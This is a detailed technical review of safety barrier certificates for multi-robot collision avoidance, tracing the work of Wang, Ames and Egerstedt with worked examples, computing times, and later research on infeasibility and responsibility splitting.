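# Safety barrier certificates for collision-free multi-robot systems: the work of Wang, Ames and Egerstedt

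## How collision avoidance became a constraint on commands, 2014 to 2016

A safety barrier certificate is a set of constraints on the commands given to a team of robots. As long as the commands satisfy the constraints, every pair of robots stays at least a specified distance apart. At every control step, a small optimization picks the permitted commands closest to those the robots would otherwise have followed. Li Wang, Aaron Ames and Magnus Egerstedt, who worked together at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave the method its main form in 2017 in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*. The method belongs to control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. Most of its components existed by 2016.

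Designers of robot teams usually begin with the task, such as holding a formation, covering an area or tracking a boundary. The controller that pursues the task, called the nominal controller, takes no account of collisions, so a separate hand-made routine takes over when robots come too close. Wang and colleagues accept that this works as long as the nominal controller runs most of the time. With more robots in the same space, the avoidance routine runs most of the time, and the robots avoid one another instead of doing the task. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, object that building collision avoidance into each task controller would mean reworking coordination controllers that already exist. They wanted a layer that could sit beneath any nominal controller and be minimally invasive, meaning that it makes the smallest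 change to the nominal command, measured by least squares, that keeps the robots safe.

In their 2017 paper, Wang and colleagues give reasons for not using three earlier methods with similar aims. In 1998 Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry treated a pair of aircraft as opponents in a differential game, a contest in continuous time, and looked for evasive manoeuvres that stay safe whatever the other aircraft does. Finding them means solving a partial differential equation over all the joint states of the two aircraft, which can take too much computation for real-time use even with only two. Velocity obstacles need far less computation. Each robot works out which velocities would lead to a collision and chooses among the rest. Wang and colleagues object that this method assumes constant velocities and unlimited acceleration, which makes it a poor fit for fast-moving robots. Their objection applies better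 to the basic method than to one of the works they cite for it, a 2011 paper in which van den Berg and colleagues extend velocity obstacles to robots with limited acceleration. In 2012 Mellinger, Kushleyev and Kumar planned whole trajectories for quadrotors with a mixed-integer quadratic program, an optimization in which some variables may take only whole-number values. This method takes too much computation for large swarms.

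### Safe sets and barrier functions

The alternative starts from a function h of the system's state, which for a robot team means all the positions and, where they matter, all the velocities. The safe set is the set of states where h is at least zero. It is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) recount in *Control Barrier Functions* that Nagumo found the exact condition for this in the 1940s, for a system without commands. The function h must not be decreasing at any point on the edge of the set, where h = 0, and its gradient must not vanish there. This condition does not restrict how h changes inside the set, so a controller built on it alone could do nothing until the robots reached the edge and then intervene abruptly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical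 Systems* that control laws of this kind are discontinuous and may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth.

In the 2000s, Prajna and colleagues approached invariance through verification, which means proving that a given system can never reach an unsafe state. Their barrier certificate is a function that is at most zero at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never increasing as the system runs. If such a function exists, it proves that the system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one, without anyone computing every state the system could reach. With the sign flipped to match h, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere. This is far too strict as a rule for choosing commands. If h measures the gap between two robots, then robots ten metres apart may never move closer together, even when there is no risk of collision. The first definition of a "control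 barrier function", which extended barrier certificates to systems with commands, effectively kept this restriction.

The loosening came in 2014 from Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*. They worked with a function B that grows without limit at the edge of the safe set, for example B = 1/h. Earlier work required dB/dt ≤ 0; they required only dB/dt ≤ γ/B, for some positive number γ. Deep inside the safe set B is small, so the bound is loose and the system may head for the edge. Close to the edge B is very large and the bound tightens towards zero. Since dB/dt equals −(dh/dt)/h² when B = 1/h, the same condition reads

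dh/dt ≥ −γh³.

In the worst case, h falls at exactly this rate, so h(t) = 1/√(2γt + 1/h(0)²), which keeps decreasing but never reaches zero. The 2017 certificates still used the cubic form.

The example in the 2014 paper was a car following another while trying to hold a speed chosen by the driver. The gap in metres had to be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour. A quadratic program (QP), an optimization with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, included both the speed goal and the gap requirement. The speed goal had a slack variable, which let the program relax it with a penalty. The gap constraint had no slack variable, so the car gave up the chosen speed when the two conflicted.

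Later papers state the condition on h directly:

dh/dt ≥ −κ(h),

where κ is a strictly increasing function with κ(0) = 0. A function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the region of interest, some allowed command satisfies this inequality. In words, κ(h) is a limit on how fast h may fall, and the limit itself falls to zero as h does. To cross zero, h would have to be dropping at a moment when the condition forbids any drop. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Multi-objective Compositions for Collision-Free Connectivity Maintenance in Teams of Mobile Robots*, make this precise with a comparison. Take a quantity z that starts level with h and falls as fast as the rule permits, so that dz/dt = −κ(z). It sinks towards zero and never passes below, and h can never drop beneath z. With κ(h) = γh, for instance, h is always at least h(0)e^(−γt).

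The condition also helps if a measurement error or a push takes the system out of the safe set. Outside the set, h is negative, so κ(h) is negative too, and the inequality forces h to rise. A command that satisfies the condition therefore brings the system back towards the set. The robot papers rely on the invariance theorem in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* by Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), who also studied how the guarantee holds up when the model of the system is slightly wrong.

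Ames and colleagues state that the rule is as permissive as a safety condition can be, because if any controller keeps a closed and bounded safe set invariant, then h satisfies the condition for some κ. But a designer has to fix κ beforehand, and a cautious choice rules out many safe commands.

For systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u the command, dh/dt depends linearly on u. Since the state is known at any given moment, the barrier condition is a linear inequality in the command. The QP filter takes the nominal command û and finds the u that minimizes ‖u − û‖² subject to that inequality. If û already satisfies it, the filter leaves û unchanged. Otherwise, with a single constraint and no limits on the command, the solution is the point on the constraint's edge nearest to û, which a short formula gives without an iterative solver. The invariance theorem also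 requires the controller to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in the state can change the command only by a proportionally small amount. Xu and colleagues give conditions under which the QP's solution has this property.

### Two robots driving at each other

The plainest multi-robot case appears in Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium*, a description of a laboratory whose robots outside users program over the internet. Each robot is a single integrator, a model whose command is a velocity that the robot takes on at once. For robots i and j at positions xᵢ and xⱼ, with safety distance Ds between their centres,

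h = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² − Ds².

Differentiating and choosing κ(h) = γh gives the constraint

2(xᵢ − xⱼ)·(uᵢ − uⱼ) ≥ −γh.

The gain γ is a positive number that sets how fast robots may approach the edge of the safe set. The constraint applies only to the part of the relative velocity along the line between two robots, so it does not limit how fast they circle each other. If d is the distance between them, their closing speed may not exceed γ(d² − Ds²)/(2d).

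Suppose that the robots are 0.5 m apart, that Ds is 0.3 m and that γ is 1 per second. Then h = 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 m², and the highest permitted closing speed is 0.16 m/s. If the nominal controllers send each robot towards the other at 0.1 m/s, the closing speed would be 0.2 m/s, which is 0.04 too much. Splitting the cut equally makes the sum of squared changes smallest, so the QP slows each robot to 0.08 m/s. The same arithmetic at other distances shows the filter fading in:

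| Distance between centres | h | Highest closing speed | Speed of each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.91 m² | 0.455 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.16 m² | 0.16 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.07 m² | 0.088 m/s | 0.044 m/s |
| 0.35 m | 0.0325 m² | 0.046 m/s | 0.023 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For these nominal commands, the filter begins to act when the robots are about 0.56 m apart. Doubling γ reduces that distance to about 0.42 m, so with a larger gain the robots brake later and more sharply. If both nominal controllers keep driving the robots toward each other, h decays in proportion to e^(−t). Three seconds after they were 0.5 m apart, the robots are 0.313 m apart and almost still, safe from collision but unable to get past each other.

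"Minimally invasive" means the least total squared change to commands across the team, so a robot that was doing nothing may have to move. If one robot has a nominal command of zero and the other approaches at 0.2 m/s, again from 0.5 m away, a QP that treats both together still divides the cut in closing speed equally. The moving robot slows to 0.18 m/s and the parked robot backs away at 0.02 m/s.

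If the robots start safely apart, the all-zero command, which keeps them standing still, satisfies every pairwise constraint, however many robots crowd together. Pickem and colleagues note this for a single pair. It is no longer guaranteed once the model includes the time robots need to brake.

### From equal robots to unequal ones

Borrmann, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Control Barrier Certificates for Safe Swarm Behavior*, applied the barrier-function QP to robot teams using the harder double-integrator model, in which the command is an acceleration. They first built a centralized version, in which one QP computes every robot's command, and then a decentralized version that needs less computation and scales better. They tested the method in simulation and on several mobile robots. In these first certificates, the two robots in a pair shared responsibility for avoidance equally, which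 makes sense when the robots are alike.

A heavy robot that brakes slowly cannot do half the braking needed to avoid a more agile one. In their 2016 paper on heterogeneous teams, Wang and colleagues therefore divided responsibility for avoiding collisions according to each robot's acceleration limit. The constraint for a pair sets a maximum for their combined acceleration towards each other, which is negative when they must brake. In the simplest of the paper's three divisions, each robot's share of this maximum is its own acceleration limit divided by the sum of both limits. The more agile robot therefore gets the larger share of both the permitted acceleration and the required braking.

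Wang, Ames and Egerstedt's preferred way of dividing the constraint between two robots depends on the neighbour's acceleration limit, which a robot may not know. The robot can use an estimate instead, starting from the lowest plausible value and raising it when it sees the neighbour accelerate harder. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt prove that underestimating the limit keeps the pair safe. They also prove that two robots may use different gains, in which case the pair behaves as though it had a weighted average of the two. In simulation, the robot with the larger gain drove straight on and the other went around it, which they compare to the priority of an ambulance in traffic.

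Their physical test used one Magellan Pro, a robot 41 cm across with an acceleration limit of 0.5 m/s², and three Khepera III robots, 13 cm across with a limit of 2.0 m/s². The duty to avoid a collision is divided according to the ratio of these limits, so a Khepera that meets the Magellan carries four fifths of it. The nominal controller sent each robot to the opposite corner of a rectangle without accounting for the others, and a motion-capture system tracked their positions. At first the filter was inactive and all four robots drove straight ahead. Near the middle, the Kheperas turned aside while the Magellan kept going forward. Once the Magellan had slowed near its goal, the Kheperas went on to theirs, and all four arrived. The run shows that the division of duty worked on real wheeled robots, whose motion the double integrator only approximates, but a single run with four robots is weak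 evidence of reliability.

The theorem behind the test guarantees that the team is safe if its commands satisfy all the pairwise constraints, but not that such commands exist. Wang and colleagues concede in their conclusion that constraints can conflict when robots are crowded together, leaving the QP without a solution, and that robots with opposed goals sometimes stop permanently. In their other paper of that year, on keeping a team both collision-free and within communication range, they address the first problem by multiplying the barrier functions for all the pairs into a single function. This function is positive only where every factor is, so they can impose one inequality in place of many. They tried this on four Khepera III robots. Wang (2018) reports in *Multi-Robot Coordination and Safe Learning Using Barrier Certificates* that the robots had to stay more than 0.15 m apart while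 the required pairs stayed within 0.6 m. The 2017 certificates again used a separate constraint for each pair, which left open whether one command could satisfy them all.

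## The 2017 certificates for a whole team and for each robot alone

The squared-distance barrier for single integrators fails for robots that need time to brake. Its rate of change depends only on positions and velocities, so the barrier condition does not distinguish safe accelerations from unsafe ones. Its safe set also includes states in which robots cannot brake in time, such as when two are just over Ds apart and closing fast. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026), a tutorial on misuses of barrier functions, tested a rule based only on positions. In its simulations, a double integrator had to cross a 10 m square with ten obstacles, under a filter that checked only whether the predicted position two time steps ahead was clear. The robot collided in 87 to 93 percent of trials, depending on its top speed. A single integrator under the equivalent rule never collided.

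For the 2017 certificates, Wang and colleagues therefore built the braking distance into h.

### A barrier that includes braking

Let D be the distance between the centres of robots i and j, let Ḋ be its rate of change, and let αᵢ and αⱼ be the robots' acceleration limits. While the robots approach each other, Ḋ is negative and their closing speed is −Ḋ. If both brake as hard as they can along the line between them, the closing speed falls at the rate αᵢ + αⱼ. It reaches zero after the robots have used up a distance of Ḋ²/(2(αᵢ + αⱼ)), and at that point they must still be at least Ds apart:

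D − Ḋ²/(2(αᵢ + αⱼ)) ≥ Ds.

The closing speed may therefore be at most √(2(αᵢ + αⱼ)(D − Ds)). Robots that are moving apart need no check. A single function covers both cases:

h = √(2(αᵢ + αⱼ)(D − Ds)) + Ḋ.

This h is the highest closing speed that the pair could still cancel in time, minus their current closing speed. The robots only need to stop approaching each other, which they can do without coming to rest, so two robots in convoy at equal speeds can drive close together. Kim derives the version for one robot, which may approach a wall at distance p at no more than √(2αp), and notes that this gives the largest set any controller could keep safe.

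The barrier condition is still dh/dt ≥ −γh³. Let n be the unit vector pointing from robot j to robot i, and let w be the part of their relative speed at right angles to it. Working out dh/dt and collecting the accelerations on the left gives

n·(uᵢ − uⱼ) ≥ a, where a = −Ḋ√((αᵢ + αⱼ)/(2(D − Ds))) − w²/D − γh³.

The left side is the acceleration with which the commands push the two robots apart. The right side depends only on the current state, so the constraint is again linear in the commands. The first term of a is the braking needed for the current closing speed. The second term reduces this requirement to account for sideways motion, which carries the robots past each other and so slows their approach. The third reduces it by an amount that grows with the safety margin h.

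For one pair, full braking always satisfies this constraint. Inside the safe set the closing speed is at most √(2(αᵢ + αⱼ)(D − Ds)), so the first term is at most αᵢ + αⱼ, and the other two terms can only reduce a. So h is a control barrier function for the pair under the robots' acceleration limits. Kim complains that many robotics papers skip this check and treat any plausible function as a barrier. The formula for a divides by zero at D = Ds, but a pair that starts with h above zero never reaches that distance. If it did, the robots would be closing or at relative rest on arrival, which would make h zero or negative, and the condition keeps h positive.

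For example, two robots with acceleration limits of 1 m/s² and a safety distance of 0.4 m are 1 m apart and driving straight at each other with a closing speed of 1 m/s. The highest closing speed they could still cancel is √2.4, or about 1.55 m/s, so h is about 0.55 m/s. The first term of a is 1.29 m/s² and h³ is about 0.17. With γ = 1 (in s/m², because h is now a speed), a is about 1.13 m/s². If both robots were coasting, the QP would make each of them brake at about 0.56 m/s². With γ = 10, a is about −0.37 m/s², so the robots don't have to brake yet and may even accelerate towards each other by a combined 0.37 m/s². If they were also sliding past each other at 1 m/s, a with γ = 1 would drop from 1.13 to 0.13 m/s².

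If these two robots coast towards each other at a closing speed of 1 m/s, braking starts at a distance of 1.4 m with γ = 1 and at about 0.97 m with γ = 10. Braking could start as late as 0.65 m, but it would then have to be full braking.

### One program for the whole team

The centralized QP computes all the accelerations together. It minimizes the sum of ‖uᵢ − ûᵢ‖² over the team, subject to the constraint above for every pair and to the limits −αᵢ and αᵢ on each component of uᵢ. If every pair starts inside its safe set and the commands satisfy all the constraints at all times, no two robots come closer than Ds. The proof applies the invariance theorem of Xu and colleagues to each pair. Like the 2016 theorem, it assumes that suitable commands exist. Full braking establishes this for two robots but not for larger groups.

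The same constraint handles obstacles. Wang and colleagues enclose each obstacle in a circle and treat it as a robot with no command. Only αᵢ appears under the square root, because only the robot brakes, and the required distance becomes Ds/2 plus the obstacle's radius. This is valid for a moving obstacle only if its velocity is constant.

A team of N robots has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for 20 robots and 4,950 for 100. Most of these pairs are too far apart to matter. Wang and colleagues prove that robot i can ignore every robot farther away than

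Ds + (∛(2(αᵢ + α_max)/γ) + βᵢ + β_max)² / (2(αᵢ + α_min)),

where βᵢ is the robot's speed limit and the subscripts mark the largest and smallest limits in the team. If the two robots in the example each have a top speed of 0.5 m/s, the radius is 2.07 m with γ = 1 and 1.15 m with γ = 10. A designer can therefore raise γ until the radius fits within the range of the robots' sensors.

The proof takes the worst case, in which both robots drive at each other at top speed while accelerating as hard as they can. In the example with γ = 1, h is still above 1.59 m/s anywhere outside the radius, so the condition allows it to fall at more than 4 m/s². The accelerations can reduce h at a rate of at most 2 m/s², and the shrinking distance at less than 2 m/s². Together they reduce h at less than 4 m/s², so the constraint holds whatever the robots do and can be left out of the QP without changing the solution.

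This argument needs the speed limits, but the QP limits only acceleration, and a double integrator that keeps accelerating eventually exceeds any speed. On real robots the motors enforce a top speed, but a robot at that speed no longer accelerates as it does in the model. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, put speed limits into their own QP by allowing only accelerations that keep the next step's velocity within the robot's range. Adding such limits to the 2017 QP would weaken the braking argument in some encounters, such as when a fast robot catches up with a slow one that is already at top speed. The formula for h assumes that the slow robot accelerates away, which it cannot do at top speed.

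Wang and colleagues also make a smaller error. They limit speed and acceleration separately along each coordinate axis, so a robot moving diagonally can exceed both limits by a factor of √2. But in their proof they apply the same limits along the line between the robots, which makes the radius slightly too small for diagonal encounters. Multiplying the limits inside the large bracket by √2 corrects this.

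### One program for each robot

A central computer has to collect every robot's state and send back every command, and the whole team depends on it. The decentralized certificates divide each pair's constraint into two parts, using the simplest of the divisions from the 2016 paper on unequal robots:

n·uᵢ ≥ a·αᵢ/(αᵢ + αⱼ) for robot i, and −n·uⱼ ≥ a·αⱼ/(αᵢ + αⱼ) for robot j.

Adding the two inequalities gives the constraint for the pair. Each robot solves a QP with two unknowns, the components of its own acceleration, and one constraint for each neighbour within its radius. It has to measure each neighbour's relative position and velocity and know the neighbour's acceleration limit, but it does not need to know which acceleration the neighbour will choose.

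Dividing by acceleration limit ensures that each robot can always meet its obligation to any single neighbour, because a is never more than αᵢ + αⱼ and so robot i's part is never more than αᵢ. If the Magellan and a Khepera from the 2016 experiment had to brake at their full combined rate of 2.5 m/s², an equal split would require 1.25 m/s² from the Magellan, two and a half times its limit.

The safety theorem still holds. If the robots start in the safe set and every robot's command satisfies its own constraints, the team stays safe. This guarantee depends on all the robots complying. In the worked example with γ = 1, a robot whose neighbour has no certificate would supply only its own 0.56 m/s² of braking, which is half of what the pair needs.

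Wang and colleagues acknowledge that robots have to start avoiding each other earlier in the decentralized version than in the centralized one. In the worked example with γ = 10, the two robots may accelerate towards each other at a combined rate of up to 0.37 m/s². Suppose that one nominal controller commands 0.3 m/s² towards the other robot and the other commands no acceleration. The centralized QP leaves both commands unchanged. The decentralized version allows each robot only half of the combined limit, so the first robot's QP reduces its command to 0.18 m/s² even though the second robot uses none of its half.

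Wang and colleagues propose a relaxed version to recover some of this lost freedom. They multiply γh³ in each constraint by a factor that is normally 1 but that the QP can raise, subject to a penalty in its objective. Raising the factor in effect temporarily increases the gain for one neighbour. The guarantee still holds because this term is zero when h is zero. In a simulation with two robots, the relaxed certificates changed the nominal commands for 2.9 seconds in total, compared with 4.5 seconds for the ordinary decentralized ones.

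Later filters still divide each pair's constraint but set the shares differently. In *GJK-CBF* (2026), a method for robots with convex shapes, the designer chooses a share for each pair. Kim and colleagues compute the share from how well each robot can move in the direction that would separate the two.

### Simulations, computing times and robots

The main simulation placed 20 double integrators evenly around a circle and gave each a nominal controller that steered it to the opposite side. Without the certificates, they would all have met in the middle. With either the centralized or the decentralized version, they slowed near the centre and crossed without collisions. In the last snapshot of the centralized run, at time step 1,000, the robots are through the crowd and heading straight for their goals. The corresponding snapshot of the decentralized run is from step 5,000. Wang and colleagues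 attribute the slower crossing to the lack of central coordination. The fivefold difference is only a rough measure of that effect, because the snapshot times are not finishing times and the robots in the decentralized run used different controller gains from one another.

A recent result for road vehicles suggests that the penalty depends on the filter's design. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a centralized barrier filter was no safer than a decentralized one and let through the same amount of traffic. It also used its backup manoeuvre more often, 7.4 times per 1,000 vehicle steps against 3.3, because a failed check on a pair of vehicles sent both into the backup instead of one.

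Wang and colleagues timed both QPs in MATLAB on a laptop with a 2.6 GHz processor, using the neighbourhood radius in each case:

| Robots | Centralized, per update | Decentralized, per update |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.8 ms | 6.00 ms |
| 60 | 28.8 ms | 5.99 ms |
| 100 | 238.3 ms | 8.05 ms |

The centralized program can update about 35 times a second with 60 robots, but only about four times a second with 100. The decentralized computation time hardly changes, because each robot's QP has two unknowns regardless of team size. These figures cover only the optimization, not sensing or communication. In later, similar timings, Wang ran all the decentralized programs on one computer and divided the total time by the number of robots.

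The number of constraints in each robot's QP also stays bounded, since only a limited number of robots fit inside the radius. The 2017 formula for that number is too low. It divides the area of the neighbourhood by the area of a circle of radius Ds, but robots whose centres are Ds apart occupy circles of only half that radius. For a neighbourhood of radius Ds, the formula gives one neighbour, while six fit in a hexagon. In his thesis, Wang uses a larger count, which gives up to 26 neighbours for a radius of 20 cm and a safety distance of 8 cm, where the 2017 formula would give seven. Despite the error, it remains true that a robot's workload stops growing once its surroundings are full.

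For the physical tests, Wang and colleagues chose nominal controllers designed to make the robots collide. In the first test, eight Khepera III robots swapped places across a confined workspace, each running the decentralized QP. A Khepera has two driven wheels and cannot move sideways, so another controller converted the QP's accelerations into wheel motion that approximates a double integrator. The robots drove straight ahead at first, but after about six seconds they were nearing the centre and the filter was changing their commands. By 15 seconds all eight had reached their targets without a collision. In the second test, five Kheperas in a leader-follower formation travelled among fixed obstacles. The certificates distorted the formation near the obstacles, and all five robots got through without touching an obstacle or one another.

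These runs show the decentralized filter working in real time but, like the four-robot run of 2016, do not show how often it would fail. Wang and colleagues report no collision rates over repeated trials with different starting positions, gains or numbers of robots, and Wang's thesis presents the same eight-robot swap as a single run. *Enforce Barrier Certificate Constraints for Collision-Free Multi-Robot System*, an example that MathWorks supplies with its control software, applies the 2017 barrier to three simulated robots and also shows one successful run.

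Repeated trials can reveal failures that a single run misses. Kim tested a different barrier for double integrators over 100 random layouts for each combination of gain and top speed. The robot never collided with gains of 1 or 2 at any speed tested, but it collided in 82 percent of trials with a gain of 5 and a top speed of 3 m/s. Those rates do not apply to the 2017 barrier, which accounts for braking distance directly, but they show how much collision rates can depend on settings that a single demonstration holds fixed. The eight-robot swap also used the basic decentralized QP, which is not guaranteed to have a solution once a robot has several neighbours, and Wang and colleagues do not report whether it failed to find one during the run.

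## When no safe command exists or robots stop short of their goals

A parked robot might have a neighbour on each side, each 1 m away and driving straight at it at 1 m/s. As in the earlier worked example, every robot can accelerate at up to 1 m/s², the safety distance is 0.4 m and γ is 1. Each of the two pairs needs to accelerate apart at a combined rate of about 1.13 m/s². The decentralized certificates assign the parked robot half of this for each neighbour, so it must accelerate at 0.56 m/s² both to the right and to the left at the same time. This is impossible however strong its motors are, so its QP is infeasible.

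If the centralized QP leaves the parked robot where it is, the other two must each brake at 1.13 m/s², which is above their limit. No other combination of accelerations works either. Any acceleration of the parked robot relaxes the constraint with one neighbour exactly as much as it tightens the constraint with the other, so it cancels when the two constraints are added. The sum requires a combined 2.25 m/s² of braking from the other two robots, which together can brake at no more than 2 m/s².

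The robots could still stop in time, though, because each moving robot needs 0.5 m at full braking and has 0.6 m. The certificate rules out this braking because its h is based on both robots in a pair being able to brake or back away, and the parked robot cannot back away from two neighbours at once. With γ = 10 the QP has a solution at this moment, but the moving robots brake later. The braking they need exceeds their limit when they are about 0.75 m from the parked robot, and by then full braking would use up all the remaining room.

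The centralized constraints never conflict with one another, only with the acceleration limits. Without those limits, a central computer could always satisfy every pair's constraint by accelerating all the robots outward from a common point. Once the constraints are split between robots, they can conflict with one another even without acceleration limits. Etchu, Origane and Kurabayashi (2023), in *Asymmetric Design of Control Barrier Function for Multiagent Autonomous Robotic Systems*, prove this for three robots in a line, using a different barrier and an equal split. In their simulation, the outer robots started 10 m from the middle one and approached it at 5 m/s. Between about 1.5 and 3 seconds, no command satisfied both of the middle robot's constraints.

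### Relaxing the constraints or keeping room to stop

Wang and colleagues list the relaxed certificate, which lets the QP raise the gain for one neighbour at a time, as safe but without guaranteed feasibility. As long as h is above zero for every neighbour, a large enough gain loosens any constraint as far as necessary. But in a real conflict the gain has to keep growing as h shrinks. If it grows without limit, h can reach zero in a finite time, and the relaxed term is then zero however large the gain.

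For guaranteed feasibility they designed another barrier function. The basic h asks whether two robots can stop approaching each other, and the "feasible" certificate asks whether both can come to a complete stop. A robot with speed v and acceleration limit α covers v²/(2α) while braking in a straight line. Every point on that path lies within v²/(4α) of its midpoint. Let M be the distance between the midpoints of the two robots' braking paths. The new function is

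ĥ = M² − (Ds + vᵢ²/(4αᵢ) + vⱼ²/(4αⱼ))².

If ĥ is at least zero, every point on one path is at least Ds from every point on the other, so the robots can brake to a stop without coming too close. Checking two midpoints replaces checking the distance throughout the manoeuvre.

The feasible certificate requires more distance between robots than the basic one. Suppose two robots drive one behind the other at 1 m/s, each with an acceleration limit of 1 m/s², so that each needs 0.5 m to stop. The feasible certificate keeps them at least 0.9 m apart, while the basic one would allow any distance above 0.4 m.

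Each robot again solves its own QP, now with constraints derived from ĥ. If the QP has no solution, the robot brakes as hard as it can, stops, and waits until one exists. In the two-robot simulation that compared the basic and relaxed certificates, the feasible certificates intervened for 5.4 seconds, longer than the basic (4.5 seconds) and the relaxed (2.9 seconds). This comparison measures how cautious each version is, but it does not test the feasible certificates' main purpose, because a robot with one neighbour can always satisfy its constraint under the basic certificates.

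### What happens when only one robot brakes

Wang and colleagues give a lemma that two robots stay at least Ds apart if both brake fully from a state with ĥ ≥ 0. They also give a theorem that a robot using the braking controller always remains safe. They prove the theorem for one robot at a time. The barrier keeps the robot safe while the QP has a solution, and otherwise the robot brakes and stops.

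On a close reading, this proof does not cover a robot that brakes while its neighbour continues. The neighbour's QP may still have a solution, and following it can take the neighbour off the braking path that the lemma assumes. The barrier argument does not cover this case either, because it requires both robots to meet their shares of the pair's constraint. Full braking would solve a robot's QP if it met all of that robot's shares, so a robot that brakes because its QP is infeasible must violate its share of the constraint with at least one neighbour.

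This gap can let a moving robot breach the safety distance around a parked one. In the published constraint, the coefficient of a robot's own acceleration is zero when the robot is stationary, so no acceleration it chooses can contribute its share. Wang and colleagues interpret this as freedom for the parked robot, since others can react in time. The other robots could do so, but their constraints do not require it. For example, suppose a robot drives at a parked one from 1 m away at 1 m/s, with the same limits as before and γ = 1. ĥ is positive, but the parked robot's QP is infeasible, so the controller keeps it stationary. The moving robot's QP has a solution, but at first it requires braking at only 0.36 m/s², while stopping in time takes 0.83 m/s². If its nominal controller lets it coast, the moving robot reaches the safety distance still travelling at about 0.8 m/s.

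Jankovic and Santillo (2020), in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, also concluded that the braking remedy works only if all robots brake together, including those whose QPs still have solutions. In their simulation, which used a different barrier and an equal split, two robots tried to pass a stationary one from opposite directions. The stationary robot's QP became infeasible, but the robot was already at rest, so braking had no effect. The other two kept following their own solutions and collided with it. Jankovic and Santillo suggest that each robot could also solve its neighbours' QPs and brake as soon as any of them becomes infeasible. This takes more computation and doesn't settle when to stop braking. If the robots resume as soon as every QP has a solution, they may move jerkily, and if they wait until all have stopped, they lose time.

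### Dividing the duty differently

If the contradiction comes from how the robots split responsibility for avoiding collisions, a better split may remove it. Etchu and colleagues let each robot's share depend on its speed, so that moving robots take over responsibility from one that is hemmed in. They tested this in simulation and on real robots converging on one place.

Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, choose the shares by optimization. They start from an exact test for whether a QP has a solution, which generalizes the addition used above for the parked robot. They multiply each constraint by a weight that is zero or positive and add the results. The QP is infeasible exactly when some choice of weights makes the total demand exceed what all the motors can supply. Under the usual constructions,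 changing the gains alters only the demand, so tuning cannot give the robots more braking power.

The same test applies to each robot's own QP. At every step, a linear program chooses the shares that make the smallest margin of any robot as large as possible. The pair's safety condition holds for any shares that add up to one, so the program can change them freely from step to step. But the program needs the state of the whole team, so the method again requires a central computer, which the decentralized certificates had made unnecessary. That computer only has to send out the shares, and each robot still computes its own command.

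Sah and Keshavan simulated 6 to 12 vehicles crossing a square 5.2 m wide. Each vehicle could accelerate only along its heading. They ran 160 random tasks with identical vehicles and 160 with mixed ones, whose acceleration limits differed by up to a factor of four:

| Division of each constraint | Infeasible steps, identical vehicles | Infeasible steps, mixed vehicles | Unsafe runs, mixed vehicles |
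|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50.4% | 51.0% | 118 of 160 |
| Weighted by capability | 48.2% | 49.2% | 121 of 160 |
| Optimized | 6.0% | 6.2% | 24 of 160 |
| None (centralized QP) | 6.8% | 5.6% | not reported |

The reduction from 118 unsafe runs to 24 is therefore relative to the equal split. Sah and Keshavan attribute that split to the 2017 paper, which actually divides according to acceleration limits. The two rules are the same for identical vehicles, but the 2017 rule was not tested on mixed ones. The capability-weighted rule comes from Kim and colleagues. The vehicles and the barrier also differ from those in the 2017 paper, so the unsafe-run rates do not apply to double integrators. Even with the best split, 15 percent of the mixed runs were unsafe.

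The test can also identify which pair is responsible for a conflict. Relaxing the pair it identified made the QP feasible again in 94 percent of 52 conflicts. Simple rules, such as relaxing the closest pair, succeeded in only 4 to 6 percent.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance*, keep the equal split and try to prevent drones from reaching positions where their constraints contradict one another. If all of a drone's neighbours lie in the same octant of its own coordinate frame, it can move away from all of them at once. An added constraint pushes the drones towards such arrangements, but the QP can violate it for a penalty, so infeasibility is rarer but still possible.

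Zhong and colleagues justify their remedy by arguing that contradictions become likelier from seven drones upwards, because a centralized QP then has at least as many pairwise constraints as command variables. But their drones can accelerate in any direction except when pointing straight up or down, so the outward-acceleration argument applies and the centralized constraints do not contradict one another. The contradictions come from the split, where they also apply their remedy. They compared it with an equal split over 100 simulated runs for each scenario and team size. When two groups totalling 150 drones flew at each other, the remedy reduced the average number of infeasible steps from 215 to 164 and raised the share of drones that arrived without a collision from 89.1 to 95.6 percent. There were no collisions in real flights with four, six and eight drones.

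### A program that always has a solution

Jankovic and Santillo avoid infeasibility altogether in the centralized case by changing the barrier condition. They use the squared distance minus its required minimum, as for single integrators, but constrain its second derivative, because that is where acceleration appears:

d²h/dt² + l₁ dh/dt + l₀h ≥ 0.

The numbers l₁ and l₀ are chosen so that s² + l₁s + l₀ = 0 has two negative roots, one of which we call −λ. If every robot brakes in proportion to its own velocity, with uᵢ = −λvᵢ, then the left side of each pair's constraint is at least twice the pair's squared relative speed, so every constraint holds. This braking works for any number of robots if they start in a safe set that also limits how fast each pair may approach.

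Their QP has no acceleration limits. But the proportional braking never exceeds λ times a robot's speed, so a speed limit can keep the braking within what the robot can achieve. With λ = 2 per second, robots that can brake at 1 m/s² would have to stay at or below 0.5 m/s.

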